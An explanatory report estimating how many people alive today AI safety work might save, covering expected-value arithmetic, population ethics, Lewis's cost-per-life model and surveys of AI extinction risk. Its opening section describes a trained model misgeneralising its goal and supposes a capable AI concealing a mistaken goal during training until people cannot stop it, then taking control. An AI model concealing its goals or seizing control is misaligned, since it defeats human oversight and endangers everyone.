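# How many living people AI safety work can be expected to save, and how that compares with long-term estimates

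## What does it mean to say that AI safety work saves living people?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of this work deals with everyday failures, such as biased or faulty output, but arguments about saving lives mostly concern possible catastrophes in which AI systems more capable than people kill a large share of humanity or take permanent control of the world. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, sketches how this might happen. Developers train a system by rewarding the outputs they want, but the system can end up pursuing something else that merely coincided with the reward during training. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin,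 the model kept going right. A far more capable system with a mistaken goal could have reason to perform well in training and conceal that goal until people could no longer stop it.

Advocates of AI safety work have usually defended it by pointing to the enormous number of people who may one day live if humanity survives. A catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now. There are about 8 billion of them, and they have reason to want it prevented even if nobody comes after them. A near-term estimate of the value of safety work counts only the benefits to people alive today, while a long-term estimate also counts the future people who will exist only if humanity avoids the catastrophe.

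### Expected lives saved

Nobody can name a person whom AI safety research has saved from extinction, and probably nobody ever will, because a catastrophe that fails to happen leaves no list of survivors. The claim is about probabilities. Suppose 1,000 people live below a dam that has a 1% chance of bursting this year and killing them all, and that repairs would bring the chance down to 0.9%. That is a cut of 1 in 1,000 in a risk to 1,000 people. Across 1,000 valleys like this one, ten dams would burst without repairs and nine with them, so repairing all 1,000 dams saves one valley, or 1,000 people. Each repair therefore saves one life on average. In general:

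expected lives saved = fall in the probability of the catastrophe × number of people it would kill

Each dam repair saves one expected life, but any single repair saves either nobody or everybody in the valley, and almost always nobody. A safety device that cut the separate risks of 1,000 motorists by 1 in 1,000 each would also save one expected life, but it would save people one or two at a time. Reducing extinction risk is like repairing the dam, because everyone shares the same risk.

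The same multiplication works for the whole world. A cut of 1 in 1,000 in the probability of an event that would kill all 8 billion people saves 8 million expected lives. Some researchers call a cut of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe a microdoom. It saves 8,000 expected lives if the catastrophe would kill everyone, and proportionally fewer if some people would survive. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so a cut of 1 in 1,000 in its probability saves at least 5 million expected lives.

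This way of counting is ordinary. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), the American judge and law professor Richard Posner applied it to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. If such a wave comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, he wrote, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, and a warning system that prevented many of those deaths at moderate cost would be worth having. Historical records can supply the frequency of tsunamis, but not of global catastrophes in Shulman and Thornley's sense, because none has ever happened.

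Shulman and Thornley use a thought experiment instead of a frequency. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in whatever we are unsure about, with the share of worlds where something is true matching how likely it is on the evidence. They claim that a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would need more detail than their chapter has room for. The arithmetic is as simple as it was for the tsunami, but the probability is a judgement, so the result is no more certain than that judgement.

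### What the work consists of

In this report, AI safety covers four kinds of work. Technical research includes alignment, which aims to make powerful systems do what their developers intend, and interpretability, which aims to explain what goes on inside a neural network. Governance covers the norms, policies and institutions that shape how companies and states develop AI. Evaluation means testing systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It prevents deaths only if somebody acts on the results, for example by fixing a system or holding back its release.

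A government could slow a dangerous technology through regulation or even, in an example from Shulman and Thornley, by paying researchers large salaries to do other things. Slower development gives safety researchers more time, but it may also deprive living people of technologies that would have extended their lives, such as cures for diseases. A near-term estimate has to subtract those losses and add any lives saved because measures against the very worst outcomes also prevent smaller disasters.

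### Which reduction, and in what units

"This programme cuts the risk by 1%" can mean that the risk falls by one percentage point (an absolute reduction) or by 1% of its starting level (a proportional reduction). In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, Gregory Lewis (2018) used a proportional reduction, supposing that a project could bring a 1% risk over the century down to 0.99%. The same proportional reduction in a 10% risk would be expected to save ten times as many lives.

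| Risk before | Risk after | Absolute reduction | Proportional reduction | Expected lives saved, if all 8 billion would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.01 points | 1% | 800,000 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.1 points | 1% | 8 million |
| 10% | 9% | 1 point | 10% | 80 million |
| 10% | 9.9999% | 0.0001 points (one microdoom) | 0.001% | 8,000 |

Two people who agree on what share of the risk a research programme removes can therefore still differ tenfold on how many people it saves, because they disagree about how large the risk was to begin with.

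A count of lives also leaves out how much longer each person would live. Preventing a death adds years to someone's life, and each of those years is a life-year. Lewis estimated that a sudden extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each person, so 8 million expected lives come to 260 million life-years. The choice of unit matters most in comparisons with charities that protect small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. One reader of Lewis pointed out that counting only lives puts a malaria charity at a disadvantage. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, also weights each year by the health or quality of life in it. Lewis expected this to lower his results only modestly. Even halving them would require assuming that all survivors live in a condition about as bad as major depression or blindness.

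The last distinction is between marginal and average effects. The marginal effect of safety work is what the next dollar or researcher adds, and the average effect is the total effect divided by the number of dollars or researchers. The two can differ, as an invented example in Shulman and Thornley shows. In it, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning network would halve the chance that an outbreak runs out of control. Either measure alone would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.5%, but once one is in place, adding the other would only reduce it from 0.5% to 0.25%. Together they would remove 0.75 percentage points of risk, an average of 0.375 each, but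 a donor who funds the second measure would remove only 0.25.

The value of working on a danger depends on how much the work reduces it, as well as on the danger's size. A 10% risk to 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, but that number doesn't measure what a grant would achieve. In *The Big One* (2007), the legal scholar Edward Parson criticized Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) for judging spending on a risk by comparing it with the total expected loss. Parson observed that if no available measure can reduce a catastrophic risk, the right amount to spend on measures against it is zero. In other cases, a small sum might remove the risk altogether.

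### Whose lives count

The sums so far include only people who would die in the catastrophe. Whether to add people who would never exist because of it depends on a dispute in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be.

On the total view, an additional happy life makes the world better, whoever lives it. As Lewis sketches it, creating a person who enjoys fifty happy years is just as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone who already exists. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do. In a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh pointed out that someone who strictly holds this view can call extinction terrible because of what it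 does to the living, but cannot say that it harms people who never come into existence.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden discuss a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how large the disagreement is. Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. With 8 billion people alive, the second outcome kills 7.92 billion, and the third kills the remaining 80 million as well. Someone who counts only the living will find the step from the first outcome to the second 99 times worse than the step from the second to the third. Parfit thought the step to extinction was much worse, because the 80 million survivors could have rebuilt, and every later generation depends on them.

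A near-term estimate does not require anybody to settle this. People who hold the total view also care about the living, so for them the near-term figure is one part of a larger sum, while for strict holders of the person-affecting view it is more or less the whole sum. However, one of Lewis's readers objected that most defenders of person-affecting views think future miserable lives count against an outcome, even though future happy lives do not count in its favour. Someone with that view might care more about preventing future suffering than about preventing extinction.

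"Living people" is ambiguous too. It can mean the people alive now, or whoever is alive when the catastrophe comes. The choice makes only a modest difference for an early catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans already alive in 2025. But preventing a catastrophe a century away would save almost no living people in the first sense, because hardly anyone alive now would still be alive then. Lewis noted that, if only present people count, spending the same money against the same risk ten years from now achieves less, because some of those people will have died by then and the people who replace them count for little.

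Many people find it odd to count only people alive today, because planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer seems plainly wrong even though it will kill nobody now living. Some philosophers therefore extend the person-affecting view to everyone who will exist regardless of what we do. Carl Shulman, commenting on Lewis's essay, objected that small changes in what people do today alter when couples conceive, and so which children they have. These effects spread until they have changed the identity of everyone not yet conceived. In a thousand years, nobody alive will be a particular person who was going to exist whatever we did, so condemning the bomb requires appealing to population sizes, or to whoever turns up in a given person's place. Lewis agreed, but had the impression that people with person-affecting sympathies would rather look for an answer than accept that a long enough delay makes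 a destructive act harmless. Near-term estimates use the narrow reading, which counts only people alive today and so avoids this problem, but gives no weight to the bomb's victims.

### How the question arose

The standard case for reducing existential risk came from the total view. Lewis traced it to the argument in Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* that the future could hold a vast number of lives. Posner's *Catastrophe* applied the methods regulators use to put a money value on preventing deaths. Parson reports that Posner valued the loss from human extinction by an asteroid at $600 trillion. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that to allow for future lives, and valued each life at a deliberately low $50,000. This allowance for future lives was tiny compared with Bostrom's numbers. Posner also considered superintelligent machines, but set them aside because they would need decades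 more scientific progress.

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) also used asteroids as its worked example, but it counted the value of all future human lives as the benefit of prevention. Shulman and Thornley later objected to comparing cost-effectiveness calculated on long-term assumptions with thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Matheny had done. They argued that a government that funded everything justified in this way would soon spend more than most of its citizens could accept.

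Lewis wrote in his 2018 essay that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet done the calculation on a person-affecting view. His readers knew of some rough attempts. The Oxford Prioritisation Project had estimated that £10,000 would have to reduce extinction risk by 4 × 10⁻⁸ percentage points to match a leading malaria charity. With 7.6 billion people alive, that is about three expected lives. Another reader reposted a comment about AI from the year before, which calculated that if $1 billion of research removed 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people, it would save 8 million expected lives at $125 each. The commenter added that they were probably not quite so optimistic.

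Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that a society that values a life at $10 million should pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of one death (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) built a model on that reasoning and found that most of the scenarios he considered would justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, even if the welfare of future generations were given no weight.

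## How is the number of living people saved calculated?

The dam calculation needed two numbers: the fall in the probability of a collapse and the number of people it would kill. For a global catastrophe it helps to split the second number in two, because some people might survive:

expected lives saved = people alive × share who would die × absolute risk reduction

A donor can then divide the cost by the result, and anyone who prefers life-years can multiply by the time people would otherwise have had left:

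cost per life = cost ÷ expected lives saved

expected life-years saved = expected lives saved × average remaining years per person

The first factor is the number of people alive, about 8 billion, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is the fraction of them the catastrophe would kill. It is 1 for extinction and at least 0.625 (5 billion out of 8 billion) for a global catastrophe as Shulman and Thornley define it. But it could be close to zero if AI systems took permanent control and left most people alive. That would still be an existential catastrophe, and perhaps a terrible one for the living, but preventing it would add almost nothing to the number of lives saved.

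The absolute risk reduction is also a fraction, so removing 1% of a 10% risk goes into the formula as 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the cost is one year's budget, the risk reduction must be the total that year's spending achieves, whether the effect lasts for a year or a century.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used the same formula with different letters in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They calculated the cost per life-year as C ÷ (N × L × R), where C is the cost, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the proportional reduction in risk. For a rare event, N is almost equal to the probability of the event, so N × R is the absolute risk reduction. They set L at 10¹⁶ for extinction because they counted future generations. In a near-term estimate, L is the remaining life-years of people alive today.

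### Lewis's model

Lewis took his assumption about what money can achieve from that paper. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had supposed that about $250 billion per century, spent on bringing the world's health systems up to international standards, would remove 1% of the existential risk from biological threats. He kept the 1% and applied it to extinction risk in general, at a price of $1 billion a year. With a single value for each input, his calculation runs like this:

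1. Life expectancy of 70.5 years, minus a mean age of 38, leaves 32.5 years per person.
2. 7.6 billion people × 32.5 years = 247 billion life-years at stake.
3. A 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, is 0.01% a year.
4. Removing 1% of that 0.01% lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million.
5. One millionth of 247 billion is 247,000 life-years, so $1 billion buys them at about $4,050 each.

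Lewis instead reported a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200. He also reported that the $1 billion would save about 330,000 life-years in expectation, but that works out to only about $3,000 per life-year.

The discrepancy arises because he gave his model ranges instead of single values. He built it in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet program that draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. A reader noticed that he had entered the 1% cut as a range from 0.5% to 2%, which averages 1.1%. Partly for that reason, his average risk reduction was 1.3 in a million instead of one in a million, and the expected life-years rose from 247,000 to about 330,000. But the program also calculated the cost per life-year for each draw and averaged the results. Draws in which the money achieves very little have very high costs per life-year, which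 raise that average.

The forum post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* illustrates this mistake with a simpler case. Spending $10,000 on an intervention saves 1, 100 or 199 lives, each with a probability of one third. Dividing the mean cost of $10,000 by the mean effect of 100 lives gives $100 per life (a ratio of means). The cost per life in the three cases is $10,000, $100 and about $50, and averaging these gives roughly $3,400 (a mean of ratios).

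A made-up example with two outcomes reproduces both of Lewis's averages. If $1 billion has an even chance of saving 60,000 or 600,000 life-years, it saves 330,000 in expectation, at about $3,000 each. The two outcomes cost $16,667 and $1,667 per life-year, and the mean of those costs is $9,167.

Health economists agree, at least in principle, on using the ratio of means. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) showed that it follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, whereas the mean of ratios is internally inconsistent and can recommend inefficient choices. For example, a second $10,000 intervention that always saves 50 lives costs $200 per life. Under the mean of ratios, it looks 17 times better than the first intervention, at $3,400 per life, even though the first saves twice as many lives on average.

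A commenter on the forum post defended the higher figure in some cases. A funder who supports many projects will see good and bad results average out if they vary by luck from one project to the next, but not if every project depends on the same unknown fact, such as how dangerous AI is. This distinction matters for AI, but it affects how widely the outcomes might spread, not how many lives a donor should expect to save. Someone who funds the $10,000 intervention only once still saves 100 lives in expectation. Other commenters disagreed about what to do when the cost is uncertain, but here the cost is always $1 billion.

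So $3,000 to $4,000 per life-year is a better central estimate from this model than $9,200. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. Lewis warned that choosing differently shaped distributions could change his mean by a factor of about two.

### From $130,000 to $125 per life

Without the remaining years, the same inputs give a cost per life. One millionth of 7.6 billion is 7,600 expected lives, and $1 billion divided by 7,600 is about $130,000 per life.

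The earlier calculation that one of his readers reposted gave a figure of $125. It first appeared in March 2017 in the comments on *Intuition Jousting*, a forum post about how people argue over ethics. Another commenter doubted that reducing catastrophic risks was the best use of a donation for anyone who cared only about beings alive today, and asked whether anybody had argued that it was. The reply described how someone with a "hard 'inside view'" of AI risk, meaning someone who relies on their own picture of the danger, might think. The 10% in the calculation was that person's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and they expected an extra $1 billion of safety research to remove 1% of that risk.

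In both calculations, therefore, $1 billion removes 1% of a risk to everybody alive. Their results differ by a factor of about 1,050. A factor of 1,000 comes from the size of that risk, which is 10% in one calculation and 0.01% in the other, and the slightly larger population in the 2017 version adds a further 5%. The table also includes a version of Lewis's calculation by a reader who thought that the $1 billion covered the whole century. All three rows use 32.5 years per person.

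| Calculation | Risk before the 1% cut | Absolute reduction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, $1 billion for one year | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 7,600 | $130,000 | $4,050 |
| Lewis's reader, $1 billion for the century | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 760,000 | $1,300 | $40 |
| 2017 comment, $1 billion in total | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $125 | $4 |

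The reader asked whether Lewis had undercounted the benefits by a factor of 100. Lewis answered that his model requires spending the $1 billion again every year to keep the risk down. He agreed that a single payment with the same effect on the whole century's risk would be 100 times better value. He explained that he had invented the project because people find it hard to judge directly whether a dollar could plausibly reduce the risk by one part in 10 billion.

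The same distinction explains most of the gap between $130,000 and $125. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over 50 years is 0.2% a year, which is 20 times Lewis's 0.01%. This factor of 20 reflects a disagreement about how high the risk is. The other factor of 50 comes from assuming that one payment lowers the risk for 50 years instead of one. If the research in the 2017 calculation needed $1 billion every year for those 50 years, it would cost $50 billion in total, or $6,250 per life saved.

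Either assumption can be reasonable. A method for making AI systems safer might stay useful for decades after its discovery, while a team that tests new systems needs salaries every year. "$1 billion removes 1% of the risk" can refer to spending the money once or every year, and the cost per life saved depends heavily on which the author means.

Another of Lewis's readers had worked on a model that started from almost the same stakes. It assumed 9.8 billion people in 2050 (including many not yet born) and 25 QALYs lost per death, or 245 billion QALYs. It also assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years, at £50,000 each per year, would reduce the risk from 7% to 6%. That is £5 billion for one percentage point, or about £2 per QALY. The reader later thought the cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher, because the model had underestimated the cost of researchers and overestimated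 the risk. These estimates assume extinction would destroy similar amounts of life but differ in how much risk they assume a given sum can remove.

### What the simple formula omits

The formula covers one kind of disaster, but the same work may also prevent smaller ones. A fuller estimate would do the multiplication separately for each size of disaster and add the results. One of Lewis's readers pointed out that measures against an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone would also help against one that killed 100 million, and said he wouldn't be that surprised if this raised the total value tenfold.

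The tenfold figure depends on how well the same measures work against smaller disasters. Lewis's $1 billion saves 7,600 expected lives a year from extinction, so a tenfold increase requires another 68,400. If the money also removed 1% of the risk of smaller disasters, one that killed 100 million people would have to occur about every 15 years to supply the difference. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would cut deaths from lesser biological attacks by 20% and existential risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. With a 20% cut, one such disaster every 290 years would be enough. AI safety work could follow a similar pattern if ordinary failures are easier to prevent than a takeover by a system that conceals its goals.

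If only people alive now count, the estimate falls as some of them die from other causes and the rest age, because the survivors have fewer years left to lose. One reader reworked Lewis's model for a $1 billion payment made ten years later, raising the mean age from 38 to 48. The cost per life-year rose from about $9,000 to about $12,000.

The effect is larger for calculations that cover several decades. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that today's population dies off at a steady pace over 65 years, which gives the average of 32.5 remaining years. If a catastrophe were equally likely at any time in the next 50 years, an average of 62% of today's people would still be alive when it happened. The 2017 calculation would then give 4.9 million people alive today saved instead of 8 million, at about $200 each. The commenter also wanted to help people born during his lifetime, and 8 billion is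 a reasonable headcount for that purpose. The correction is larger still over a century. A catastrophe after t years would take an average of (65 − t)² ÷ 130 years of life from each person alive today for t up to 65, and none after that. Averaged over 100 years, the loss is about 7 years per person instead of 32.5. The $40 per life-year in the table becomes about $190, so the single payment is about 22 times better than the yearly one instead of 100 times.

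The average of 32.5 years is crude, as Lewis admitted. Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth gives a healthy 75-year-old a negative number of remaining years. People who have survived childhood and middle age can expect to live past the average for newborns, so the subtraction understates the years they would lose. Millett and Snyder-Beattie allowed 50 years per life for smaller attacks, and using their figure here would lower the cost from $4,050 to about $2,600 per life-year.

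Some philosophers would also weight the years differently. Multiplying lives by remaining years assumes that death is bad for people in proportion to the good life they miss, which makes a baby's death worse than a young adult's. One of Lewis's readers argued that most people with person-affecting views prefer the time-relative interest account, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan defends. On this account, a death is worse the more closely the person is psychologically connected to the future self who would have lived, so saving a 20-year-old matters more than saving a 2-year-old. The reader guessed that this connection weakens over time at a rate equivalent to a discount of about 2% a year, which would shrink 32.5 years to about 24. Lewis doubted that the effect would be huge, because most people think of themselves as the same person from about the age of 15, but he allowed that it might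 reduce the value roughly tenfold if they are wrong about that. Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, so in their view a painless extinction wouldn't be bad for the people it killed.

The $125 estimate also excludes any improvement in the length or quality of life that well-designed AI might bring. In the same discussion under *Intuition Jousting*, Carl Shulman suggested that if AI advanced explosively within 30 years, people alive today might become so much better off that most of the value of their lives would come afterwards. One of Lewis's readers suggested, more modestly, that progress against ageing might let people live to 200. Each person would then have 162 years left instead of 32.5, and the cost per life-year would fall from $4,050 to about $810.

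## How likely is AI to kill people who are alive today?

Estimates of the yearly risk of extinction differed twentyfold, which accounts for part of the gap between $130,000 and $125 per life. Because there are no past catastrophes to count, people estimate this risk either by breaking the danger into steps or by asking many people and reporting the median answer.

Shulman and Thornley report that the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, which together imply a 10% risk. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and that outperform people in important fields. He put the overall existential risk from such systems by 2070 at more than 10%, which implies a risk of at least 15% if they become feasible (10% ÷ 65%).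 Ord and Carlsmith therefore disagree more about when advanced AI will arrive than about how dangerous it would be. Shulman and Thornley lean towards Carlsmith on the dates and towards Ord on the size of the risk.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked some of them, without giving a deadline, how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

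AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that about 10% of the 19,874 invitations drew a response and that 1,580 respondents remained after screening. The median estimate had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

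A more useful question for counting deaths is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put this question to AI experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave a 12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

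The institute asked again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Greek news site Insider.gr, summarising a Bloomberg article, gives the experts' medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for the same years were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

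Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

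Several estimates of the risk from AI are 10%, but each is for a different outcome. Ord gives a 10% chance that humanity loses its long-term potential within a century. The median AI researcher gives the same chance that humanity ever goes extinct or permanently loses power. The 2026 panel gave 10% to the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI advances quickly, and Hubinger gave 10% to the death of everyone within ten years. None of these estimates can be used directly in the formula for expected lives saved.

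### From existential catastrophe to deaths

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which most people might survive, and the answers don't show how respondents divided their 10% between the two. If half of the 10% is extinction and disempowerment kills nobody, the risk of being killed is 5%.

Shulman and Thornley treat every existential catastrophe from AI as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's 10% for AI with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and conclude that the risk of an event that deadly over a century is at least 17%. If only half of existential catastrophes from AI killed that many people, the total would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 12.5%.

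An estimate of existential risk can also be too low for this purpose, because a disaster can kill most people without ending humanity's prospects. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The project counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe. The worried group gave this a 20% chance by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. For an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. Such an event would kill about 5 billion people, but it would not count as existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

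### How AI timelines change the estimate

A near-term estimate also depends on when the danger comes. Shulman and Thornley convert a century's risk into a decade's by assuming that every decade carries the same risk. Ord's 10% for the century then becomes about 1.05% per decade, the solution to 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ = 10%. Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade is roughly ten times higher. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than ten years away, which would make this decade safer than average. But they expect better preparation to offset some of the later danger.

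To estimate how many of today's people would still be alive when a catastrophe strikes, we can reuse the rough approximation that today's population dies off steadily over 65 years, leaving a share of (65 − t) ÷ 65 alive after t years. This exaggerates early deaths, since it has 15% of people dying within a decade, whereas Shulman and Thornley cite a projection of 6.45% for Americans. Its figures are therefore somewhat too low for catastrophes that come soon. If Ord's risk is equally likely to strike in any year of the century, an average of 32.5% of today's people would still be alive when it does, so his 10% risk falls to 3.25% for a person alive today.

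Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can therefore matter as much as opinions about its danger. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. On the rough approximation, about 75% of today's people will still be alive in 2042 and none in 2098, though in reality some of today's children will still be alive then, in their seventies and eighties. If a catastrophe came as soon as the technology did, a near-term estimate would be large using the 2042 date and close to zero using the 2098 date, even though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement.

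Researchers' forecasts for the arrival of such machines have also moved closer, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away by the end of 2024. That raises the share of people who would live to see them from 31% to 72%, which more than doubles a near-term estimate even if nobody has become more worried about what the machines would do. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects them later, in 2050, which gives a share of 63%.

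A catastrophe may also be more likely if advanced AI arrives early. Both optimists and pessimists on the 2026 forecasting panel thought fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The experts put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

### Catastrophes that some people survive

The 2026 panel's forecasts are the easiest to convert because they have deadlines and a minimum number of deaths. The calculation below starts from the median expert's forecast of 5% by 2100.

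1. The 5% divides into 0.3% by 2030, another 1.7% by 2050 and another 3% by 2100.
2. On average, 97% of today's people will be alive during the first period, 78% during the second and 26% during the third.
3. Multiplying each risk by its share and adding the results gives 2.4%.
4. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, 2.4% of 8 billion would be 192 million expected deaths.
5. A catastrophe counts if it kills just over 10%, however. If a quarter of them killed everyone and the rest killed 10%, the average would be 32.5%, and the expected deaths would fall to 62 million.

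The quarter in the last step comes from the 2022 tournament, in which the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%. It is only a rough estimate, because those experts were a different group and medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other. Extinction accounts for 48 million of the 62 million deaths. The other 14 million is a minimum, because it assumes that every catastrophe short of extinction kills only a tenth of humanity. If these catastrophes killed half of humanity on average, they would add 72 million deaths instead.

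Smaller disasters are much more likely, but they add little to the expected death toll unless they are still very large. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event killed exactly 50 people, that chance would equal 31 expected deaths. Longterm Wiki summarises another of the institute's studies, in which the median biosecurity expert thought that certain advances in AI would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. That increase means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and many more if such epidemics tend to kill millions.

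*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports higher probabilities for a lower threshold of harm. In late 2025, a group of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Either a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so these probabilities cannot be converted into numbers of deaths.

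The table applies the timing correction to the other headline figures. Every row assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone, so the results are upper limits for sources that also counted disasters with survivors.

| Whose estimate | Headline risk | When it would strike | Expected deaths among people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | 10% | Any year in the next 10 | 740 million |
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% | Any year to 2100 | 700 million |
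| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 600 million |
| Ord | 10% | Any year in the next 100 | 260 million |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 5% | As in the worked example | 190 million |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | 2.4% | Their own forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 88 million |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | Any year to 2100 | 4 million |

### Reasons to doubt the figures

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The institute once asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples, it was 1 in 15 million. For 8 billion people, those medians imply 400 million and about 530 expected deaths. AI researchers' answers varied less in the 2023 survey, where between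 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. But those wordings were much closer to one another, so the comparison doesn't show that experts are resistant to the effect. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

People who fear AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the share giving at least a 10% risk would fall from 40% to about 20%, which he called a significant revision. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias, but such a check can only compare groups by what is known about the people who didn't respond, and that doesn't include their views on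 extinction.

The sample may also be missing some of the most worried people. AI Impacts thinks it has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than people at those companies. But recruiting from the companies also introduces bias. In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of these companies. It says it found them through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median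 answer of about 50% to a question adapted from AI Impacts'.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answers agreed with the researchers' latest median, but this adds little independent evidence because the models were trained on what people have written, including discussions of these surveys.

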